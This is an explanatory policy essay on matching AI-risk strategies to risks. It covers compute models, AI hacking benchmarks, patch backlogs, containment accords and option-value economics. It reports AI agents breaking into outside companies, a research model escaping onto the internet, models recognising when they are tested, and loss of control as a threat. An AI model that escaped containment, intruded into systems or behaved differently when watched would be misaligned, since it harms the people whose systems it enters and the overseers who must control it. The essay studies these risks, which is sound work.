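Gan models one company that uses 50 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control on the way. A regulator tries to reduce that chance without depriving customers of more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

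The danger at each moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where v is the speed of progress. The term h is the danger of having models at the current level at all, which builds up month by month. The term k is the danger of each further step in capability, however quickly the company takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding λ over the whole period gives a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower progress gives S more time to grow before each dangerous step, but it also means more months of exposure to h.

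If the company moves a constant share of its compute from customers to safety research, raising safety's share to 14.8 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 58 per cent. If it instead devotes more than a third of its compute to safety at first and reduces this to the original 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51 per cent. This roughly halves H, from 1.39 to 0.71, without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that could also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by only another 0.91 percentage points. That advantage almost disappeared when, at the end of the 18 months, customers could immediately use all the compute that capabilities research no longer needed.

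This result, which makes slowing down look almost pointless, depends heavily on the starting shares. Gan finds that once capabilities research takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, it is better to take extra compute for safety from that research than from customers, however much customers can use. The company in Larsen and Dean's example is just past that point, at 66 per cent. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the capabilities research share could be below 64 per cent. Still, Gan concludes that on those accounts, the extra compute should come from slowing capabilities research. Cutting research also helps much more if the regulator is willing to ask more of customers.

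Several other assumptions limit what the model can show:

- Gan takes the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. The value of a year is therefore something he puts into the model, and the results cannot confirm it.
- Half of the original rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. Doubling safety research from 5 to 10 per cent of compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
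- Danger ends when AI reaches the level of top experts, for example because a system still under control helps to align its successors. In one variant where danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.
- The regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the split. A rival appears only as the 12-month deadline.

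Gan's results also depend on when safety research is most productive. In his main version, a month of safety work adds as much knowledge with early models as with later ones, so early work is best because it protects against everything that follows. When slowing capabilities research is worthwhile, he finds that most of the cut should also come early, while the models in use are less dangerous. That favours a compute cap, which takes effect at once. But if researchers keep learning more from each new generation of models, as Amodei believes they have since 2023, later months will be worth more than earlier ones. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the 18 months before it could make sense to shift compute from customers to safety later. In that case, a waiting period would be more attractive, because it slows progress most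 when AI is doing much of the research and each new model is far better than the last.

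## How quickly defences and institutions respond

The third factual question that divides the three stances is how long it takes to repair a flaw, set a standard or pass a law. Extra time helps only if someone can finish one of these responses before it runs out. If hospitals, software makers and governments respond within months, people can deal with many dangerous capabilities after they arrive. If responses take years, the case is stronger for slowing AI development or preparing long before the danger is visible.

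Computer security in 2026 is the best test so far of whether defences can keep up, because attackers and defenders both have AI models and results show up within months. Adapting is easier here in one respect, because a software maker can send a fix to millions of machines at once, while nobody can repair water pumps or deliver vaccines that way. If defences fall behind in computer security, they will probably fall behind elsewhere too, except where the danger grows more slowly.

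### How fast attacking ability grew

AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of the first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The next best model completed half the steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower.

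Both networks were small, and nobody was defending them. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI tested them.

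| Results published in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

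The attacks also became faster and cheaper from one model to the next. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

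The December result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff might have caught the attack. But the models found routes that nobody had planted, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

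Other measurements also show fast growth, but they differ on the rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research. A security planner who used AISI's November figure would have prepared for tasks to become almost three times as long within a year, rather than the almost six times implied by the February figure.

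AISI's short tasks can no longer settle the matter, because the newest models solve nearly all of the longest ones. Models still fail many harder tests, such as those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the top category.

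### What defenders found and repaired

Defenders have also used AI on a huge scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded this year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched over a thousand flaws in its core in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

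Optimists can point out that these flaws were in the software long before anyone recorded them. Finding a flaw gives the software's maker a chance to fix it, and 2026 may be the year defenders fixed decades of old mistakes. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. If AI helped attackers much more than defenders, the share should have risen.

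The same percentage also supports a pessimistic view. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 recorded flaws include about 1,400 that attackers have exploited. The same share of 2025's total, which was below 50,000, would be fewer than 700. So the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, and the share is steady only because the number of recorded flaws has doubled too. The number matters more to a victim than the share, because an intruder needs only one flaw that works. Attackers will also exploit some of this year's flaws for the first time next year.

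Microsoft can evidently produce patches at an unprecedented rate, but each customer still has to install them. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes three months to install it may be in more danger during that time than before Microsoft published it. The number of patches published is therefore much better evidence of how quickly software makers respond than of how safe their customers are.

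### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, is the clearest attempt to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. It gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), the Linux Foundation explained that open-source maintainers needed such help because AI models had begun to find unknown flaws in some of the world's most carefully secured systems and to combine several flaws into a more serious attack. The buffer lasted about five months, until the release of GLM-5.3.

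Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. The number marked as fixed rose quickly at first, then almost stopped:

- By 22 May, Anthropic knew of 97 fixes among the 1,596 flaws it had reported to maintainers, according to a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). That is about 15 fixes a week since the launch.
- By early September, around the end of the buffer, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, which means about seven a week since May.
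- By 2 November the ledger had 217 fixes, or about two a week since September. In those two months, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) compares the 217 fixes with another 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about. Fixing those at the autumn rate would take about 50 years.

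The ledger makes the response look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, the ledger doesn't include that fix. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. And many reports may not need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and Anthropic has marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates.

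False alarms and duplicates make the repair figures less worrying, but they also help explain the delay. Someone has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is real, then write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. AI has so far made flaws much easier to find than to judge. In May, Anthropic described human review as the step that limited how many flaws it could report. Its newer scanning programme passes more of that review to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

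Other projects have done better by repairing what they find. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that its initiative reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, or about 23 per cent. Red Hat, a large supplier of open-source software, had fixed 400 flaws through its Lightwell project by early October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Neither count is directly comparable with Anthropic's, since the projects choose different software and count differently. They do suggest that the backlog depends partly on who pays for the tedious work, so more funding could reduce it fairly soon.

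VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws that credit Anthropic, and knows of attacks on only two. That is about 0.5 per cent, well below the general rate of 1.4 per cent. Early repairs may have kept attackers out, or these flaws may never have been very attractive to them, so we can't tell from these figures whether the buffer worked.

### The attacks that followed

The attacks that came after the buffer mostly used other weaknesses. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had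 seen. Attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The measures defenders need are basic, which is encouraging, but organisations have known about them for years and may still not adopt them. Project Glasswing gave a powerful model to people who write and secure important software, but it could not make a small clinic change its passwords. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call such projects "important but insufficient" for this reason. They want the same AI-assisted testing extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that now lack the staff for it, and rewards for experts who find flaws outside the technology industry.

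Defenders may also be slower to use AI. In September, an NCSC official argued that defenders cannot use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an automated tool breaks something, but a company that lets AI reconfigure its own network could shut itself down. The NCSC thinks autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders still have one advantage for now, since current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect.

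Officials also took some time to see the change. In late September they had seen a record number of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks, and this was still the case in early November. Three weeks later the NCSC said that a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. These statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase more slowly than the discovery of flaws. But a government that waited for the statistics would have started responding about two months late, and the whole buffer lasts only a few months.

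### How long the next buffer may last

The length of a buffer depends on the gap between closed and open-weight models. In July, AISI measured this gap at four to seven months. The more recent measurement for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch AI's method, is six to seven months. AISI's lower figure comes from short tasks that test one skill. On multi-step attacks, the best open-weight model was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers that weaker evidence because it had few cyber ranges to test on. A joint British and American assessment summarised by AISI also found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

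AISI warned that its July measurement could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump, but GLM-5.3 then did so within the measured range of four to seven months. The same range gives a rough date for an open-weight model with the abilities used to break into Zero Energy. AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by late September, so an open-weight model with similar abilities would arrive between late January and late April 2027, unless American companies pull further ahead or Chinese developers decide not to publish their models.

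Organisations would then have two to five months from now to install the available patches and close forgotten accounts. Judging by the past eight months, open-source maintainers will not clear their backlog in that time.

### How quickly institutions acted

OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and restarted on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the changes the company made during those 11 days and the weeks that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

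Eleven days is very fast for such changes, but the response looks slower when measured from the first warning. OpenAI had disclosed around 21 July that its agents had broken into outside companies, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training. A model still got online a month later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the first break-ins. So the company took at least two months, and probably much longer, to act on a danger its own staff had described.

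The White House responded to the July disclosure in about ten weeks. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways. A second internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

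Ten weeks is quick for a government, and the accord took so little time partly because it is voluntary. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord makes it harder for six companies to call outside audits unreasonable. Whether it leads to better-contained models depends on those audits, which it gives the government no power to demand.

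The fastest response was to new findings about cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from future quantum computers. The results came from an internal Claude model. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026) concluded that the attack does not break the new US standards, which use lattice methods. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised everyone to keep moving to those standards. Three days after the papers were published, the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and still had confidence in the standards.

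Other findings, about the cryptography people use today, remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that these findings led US officials to call that same week for a faster switch to the new standards, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their cryptographic findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries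 will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Experts could respond within days because the replacement standards already existed and the switch to them had begun. A forecast about quantum computers had prompted this preparation, which turned out to help with a danger from AI too. But only the advice and the access to the findings changed that week. Banks, governments and equipment makers still have to replace the old methods in their own systems, and restricting the details gives them more time only until somebody else finds the same things.

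In all these cases, the quick responses were those a few people could carry out alone. One company can stop its own training, and one agency can publish an assessment. Installing repairs, reviewing thousands of reports and replacing old cryptography require many organisations to act, often at their own expense, and there is much less evidence from 2026 that they can do so quickly.

### What would show that adaptation is keeping up

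Most of the popular figures are poor guides to this. A count of flaws found rises when defenders do well and also when software gets worse, and the exploited share can stay flat while the damage doubles. Better measures compare the speed of repair with the speed of attack:

| Measure | Adaptation is keeping up | Adaptation is falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws that attackers exploit | It levels off in 2027, even if defenders record many more flaws | It doubles again |
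| Time until users have installed the repair for a serious flaw | Usually under four months, the shortest measured open-weight gap | Usually longer than the gap |
| Backlog of AI-found flaws in open-source software | Fixes and rejections outnumber new reports | Confirmed flaws keep piling up |
| Tests on networks with active defenders | Defenders notice and stop most attacks | Models finish before anyone reacts |
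| Kind of organisation that attackers get into | Mainly those that neglect the basics, and fewer of them each year | Well-run ones too, through flaws nobody knew about |
| Escapes of models from AI companies' tests | Companies report them quickly, and the same failure does not recur | A similar escape follows each new set of controls |

The second measure may be the most important, but nobody yet publishes a good figure for it across hospitals, schools and local governments. The fourth is easier to obtain. AISI has said since the spring that it wants to add active defences to its ranges, and running Zero Energy again with a security team on duty would show how much of the December result depended on nobody watching. If the team usually caught GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be strong evidence for the optimists, particularly if the team was no larger than an ordinary company can afford.

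On the day AISI published the December result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. If an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities arrives by the spring, the number of break-ins over the following months will show how many organisations followed that advice.

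## Which stance suits which risk

A company that ignores the NCSC's advice may lose data, money and some weeks of work, but it will usually recover. People also fear harms from AI that nobody could undo, so the record on hacking cannot show how to deal with all of them. Four properties of a risk do most to determine which stance suits it:

- Foreseeability is how early and how reliably people can tell that a danger is coming. Predicting depends on it.
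- Control over the source is whether somebody can reliably stop or delay the capability. Steering depends on it.
- Relative speed is how fast the harm spreads compared with the time people need to build and install a defence. Adapting after a danger appears depends on it.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the harm, or at least survive it and rebuild. The less they can, the less they can rely on learning from mistakes.

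Choosing a strategy based on a risk's properties has precedents outside AI. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, describe a German scheme that considers uncertainty, reversibility and delayed effects as well as probability and damage. For dams and nuclear plants, where a disaster is very unlikely but would be terrible, they recommend reducing the possible damage, increasing resilience and planning for emergencies. Where both the probability and the damage are uncertain, they recommend precaution and containment, whereas Wildavsky preferred resilience when people can predict little. Reversibility explains much of this difference, because the uncertain risks in the German scheme include widespread and permanent damage to the environment.

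### A small model

In this reference's own illustration, which uses invented numbers, a defence takes 12 months to build. The capability it guards against first appears in one company's model and is available to anyone who wants it 4 months later. If defenders start work when the capability first appears, they finish 8 months after it has spread, leaving society exposed for those 8 months.

A rule that delays the spread by 2 months leaves 6 exposed months. Suppose forecasters instead give a warning 8 months before the capability appears. A government that acts on the warning has the defence ready when the capability appears, but governments act on such warnings only half the time. Society therefore has either no exposed months or 8, for an average of 4. With both the forecast and the delay, it has either none or 6, for an average of 3.

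| Policy | Average exposed months | Chance of no exposure | Chance of disaster if each exposed month carries a 5 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response alone | 8 | None | 34% |
| Delay of 2 months | 6 | None | 26% |
| Forecast 8 months ahead | 4 | One half | 17% |
| Forecast and delay | 3 | One half | 13% |

If the harm is a stream of thefts that banks can refund, average exposure is the right measure. Every policy reduces it, and the combination reduces it most. But if any exposure is fatal, only the chance of no exposure matters, because 6 exposed months would kill everyone just as 8 would. That chance is zero with response alone or with the short delay, and one half with the forecast, whether or not the delay is added.

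A 2-month delay could still help against a fatal danger if the warning came late, because a warning 6 months ahead would then be early enough. An 8-month delay would give complete protection without any forecast. If governments acted on warnings three-quarters of the time, the chance of survival would rise to three-quarters. Against an irreversible danger, a government should therefore look for the measure that closes the whole gap, even if another measure reduces the average harm with less effort.

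Few real dangers are certain to cause disaster in the first month of exposure, so the table also shows a monthly risk of 5 per cent. If the monthly risk were 50 per cent, the delay alone would lower the chance of disaster only from 99.6 to 98.4 per cent.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a general argument for caution about irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions about whether to build on natural land. People who preserve the land this year can still build next year, when they know more about what it is worth, but they cannot undo the decision once they build. Arrow and Fisher called the advantage of being able to decide later "quasi-option value".

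Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. The option value is

E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where "build" and "preserve" stand for the benefits of each choice in the second period and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the value of finding out first and then choosing. The right-hand term is the value of choosing now, by comparing averages. The difference is never negative.

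The same reasoning applies to publishing an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withdraw. Suppose publishing now would bring $1 billion of benefits this year, followed by a 60 per cent chance of a further $6 billion and a 40 per cent chance of $8 billion of damage. The developer could find out which by testing the model for a year. Publishing now is worth 1 + 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8, or $1.4 billion on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 6, or $3.6 billion on average, because the developer would publish only if the model proved safe. An analyst who forgot about the tests would value waiting at only $0.4 billion and would publish at once. The option value is the $3.2 billion difference between these two estimates of the value of waiting.

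Any of four changes would reverse the conclusion:

- The first year's benefits are above $3.2 billion. Waiting then costs more than the information is worth.
- The tests reveal nothing. Waiting is then worth only $0.4 billion.
- The developer can withdraw the model. It could publish now, collect the first year's benefits and stop if the model proved harmful, which is worth $4.6 billion.
- A rival is about to publish an equivalent model. Waiting then no longer keeps the option open.

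Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. An irreversible action can therefore still be justified. The argument can also count against restrictions, because the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as the OECD points out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments would never give up new powers over AI, a strict licensing law also removes the option of returning to looser rules.

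Fisher and Hanemann discuss another exception, in which people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is any oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. It also matters how much people must do to learn, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether laboratory tests can reveal its dangers or only real use can.

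### Slower adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people can learn about the dangers just by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds

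μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology has disastrous uses, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total future loss from being stuck.

In their example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors could not switch back. μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy takes about 40 years to introduce the new technology everywhere if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points a year faster.

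There are two reasons to introduce a better technology more slowly. One is that the possible damage grows along with the technology. The other is that when growth is faster, more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

This result holds only when the damage in a sector exceeds what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They suggest letting sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait, which is a good argument for choosing a policy risk by risk. But their model is about using a technology, and a company could lose control of an AI system before selling it. The model also has a timescale of decades, so it is of little help to someone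 who expects the crucial developments in 2027.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm only by using AI. Suppose that some use of AI brings 1 unit of benefit a year, has a 40 per cent chance of also doing 3 units of damage a year, and has to run for a year before anyone can tell whether it is harmful. The first year loses 0.2 units on average. If people can then stop a harmful use and keep a safe one, the second year gains 0.6 on average, so the trial is worthwhile. If they cannot stop, both years lose 0.2 on average and they should not begin. Gans therefore favours faster adoption most strongly where people can reverse it.

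Both kinds of learning are probably at work in AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both and find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case outcome for a regulator who cannot tell what a company knows. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and raises the cap more quickly or slowly as evidence comes in. The proof assumes that the regulator responds to the evidence in society's interest.

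In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that delay forgoes large benefits. He supposes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy even with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. If safe superintelligence raised the average only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

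These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. The worthwhile wait is shortest when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting gains little.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, but he notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. People can also reject his conclusion out of self-interest. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone who expects safety research to reduce the risk substantially within a few years can accept Bostrom's calculations and still want to wait.

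### Four risks compared

The table assesses four risks against the four properties. Its entries are judgements, and the text below gives the entry each camp would be most likely to dispute.

| Risk | Foreseeability | Control over the source | Relative speed | Reversibility | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided hacking | Good for abilities, poor for attacks | Lasts some months | Software makers keep up, many users do not | Usually high | Adapting, with short delays |
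| Engineered pathogens | Kind of danger clear, date unclear | Good for materials, temporary for models | An outbreak can outrun a new vaccine | Low | Predicting, so that adapting starts early |
| Loss of control over AI | Poor | Good while training needs huge clusters | Possibly faster than any response | Possibly none | Steering |
| Job loss | Direction clear, scale unclear | Poor | Slow so far | High for economies, lower for individuals | Adapting |

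Control over AI-aided hacking lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months. Most victims can restore their systems. Both facts favour repairs and better basic security, with an adaptation buffer that gives defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models such a head start. It subtracts the losses from the delay and the harm done before the release from the benefits, so a longer head start is not always better. Further delay achieves little once defenders have made most of the repairs they will make.

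*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives another reason to adapt. Jackson expects accidents and attacks involving AI to become frequent but mostly survivable. Countries that limit the damage would then keep more of AI's benefits and could overtake rivals that developed it first. He also warns that in tightly connected systems, people may have little time to understand an error before it spreads. People who want to steer would dispute the judgement that hacking is usually reversible. Recovering from the swarm of agents that Amodei fears would be far harder than recovering from an ordinary break-in. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the possibility is a good reason to watch for attacks that spread without human direction.

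Engineered pathogens are a fairly predictable kind of danger, but the harm they cause spreads by itself. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, take the example of terrorists who release a virus. People could stop the attack beforehand, contain the outbreak before it becomes global, or make sure enough people survive to rebuild. They usually recommend spending substantially on all three. They also distinguish dangers that a few people can cause from those that require many people to cooperate. An engineered virus is the first kind, so one small group may be enough to cause the harm even if nearly everyone else behaves well.

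In the small model, DNA screening and vaccine factories are defences that take a long time to build, so waiting for the first attack would leave people exposed for many months. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with most of this, but they would dispute that governments should also restrict AI models, since an attacker still needs materials and skill. That objection would be convincing if nearly all suppliers screened their orders. Until they do, restricting AI models' most dangerous biological abilities for some months seems worthwhile, because a single mistake could kill a great many people.

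Loss of control is the clearest case for steering. It is hard to predict, because experts disagree widely about its likelihood and tests become less reassuring as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. Adapting may not work either, because loss of control could happen faster than institutions respond and there might be no recovery. Frontier training still needs huge computing clusters, which gives governments something to control.

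*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the value of a delay depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no capability by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous, and researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 of the 30 months the schedule allows. If safety research were half as productive, they would need about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

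Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that there is a real danger to steer away from, since they call catastrophic misalignment speculative. Supporters of if-then commitments would rather wait to act until tests show that a model is close to a threshold, but recent test results have been ambiguous, which is a reason not to rely on tests here. The option-value argument also favours caution, provided that researchers can learn without building more dangerous systems. If they need to study more advanced models, as Amodei believes, small steps with time to study each would suit this risk better than a complete halt.

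Job loss differs from the other three risks because thousands of employers cause it through ordinary business decisions, and no government could approve each one. So far it has also been slow enough for governments to respond as the evidence comes in, by extending unemployment pay, retraining people and changing taxes. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. A general slowdown would therefore delay much of the evidence as well as the benefits.

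People who expect AI to do nearly all white-collar work within a few years would dispute that governments have time to respond. Retraining helps little if AI learns the new job before the worker does. Jackson also warns that severe displacement could lead to a violent backlash, which would be harder to undo than a rise in unemployment. Even in a mild case, a worker who loses a career at 58 may never get it back, even if the economy recovers. Adapting suits this risk only if governments arrange support before large numbers of people need it.

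### If progress is fast or slow

Many of these disputes come from different beliefs about how fast AI will advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps. One thinks AI is overhyped, another sees it as a powerful but normal technology, and the third expects increasingly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. *Converging Risks* advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether that evidence will arrive in time.

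Speed matters a great deal in the small model. Suppose AI advances twice as fast, so that the capability spreads in 2 months and forecasters see it coming only 4 months ahead. If the defence still takes 12 months, response alone leaves 10 exposed months. Even if the government acts on the forecast, 6 remain, so forecasting alone can no longer prevent exposure. Restoring the one-half chance of avoiding it would require delaying the capability by 6 months as well. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a strict compute cap might delay it that long, but a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not.

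At half the original speed, the capability spreads in 8 months and the warning comes 16 months ahead. Response alone leaves 4 months of exposure, which a 4-month delay would remove. Someone who expects this pace can reasonably rely on adapting for most risks and see long delays as needlessly giving up AI's benefits.

Belief in fast progress strengthens the case for steering where harm is irreversible, but it does not justify slowing everything down. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement is a reason for more caution where the possible damage is large and for quicker adoption where it is small. Someone who expects very rapid progress could consistently want strict limits on frontier training and fewer obstacles to using existing AI in fields such as accounting or translation.

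The answer also depends on whether AI speeds up defence. If AI advances twice as fast but also cuts the time to build a defence from 12 months to 6, response alone leaves only 4 exposed months, and the forecast again gives a one-half chance of none. Optimists about adaptation expect something like this. AI can already help find and repair software flaws, though the slow repairs of 2026 suggest that people still limit the pace. Vaccine trials and new laws will be harder to speed up, because trials depend on how fast patients' immune systems respond, and legislators need time to agree.

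## How combinations of the stances fail

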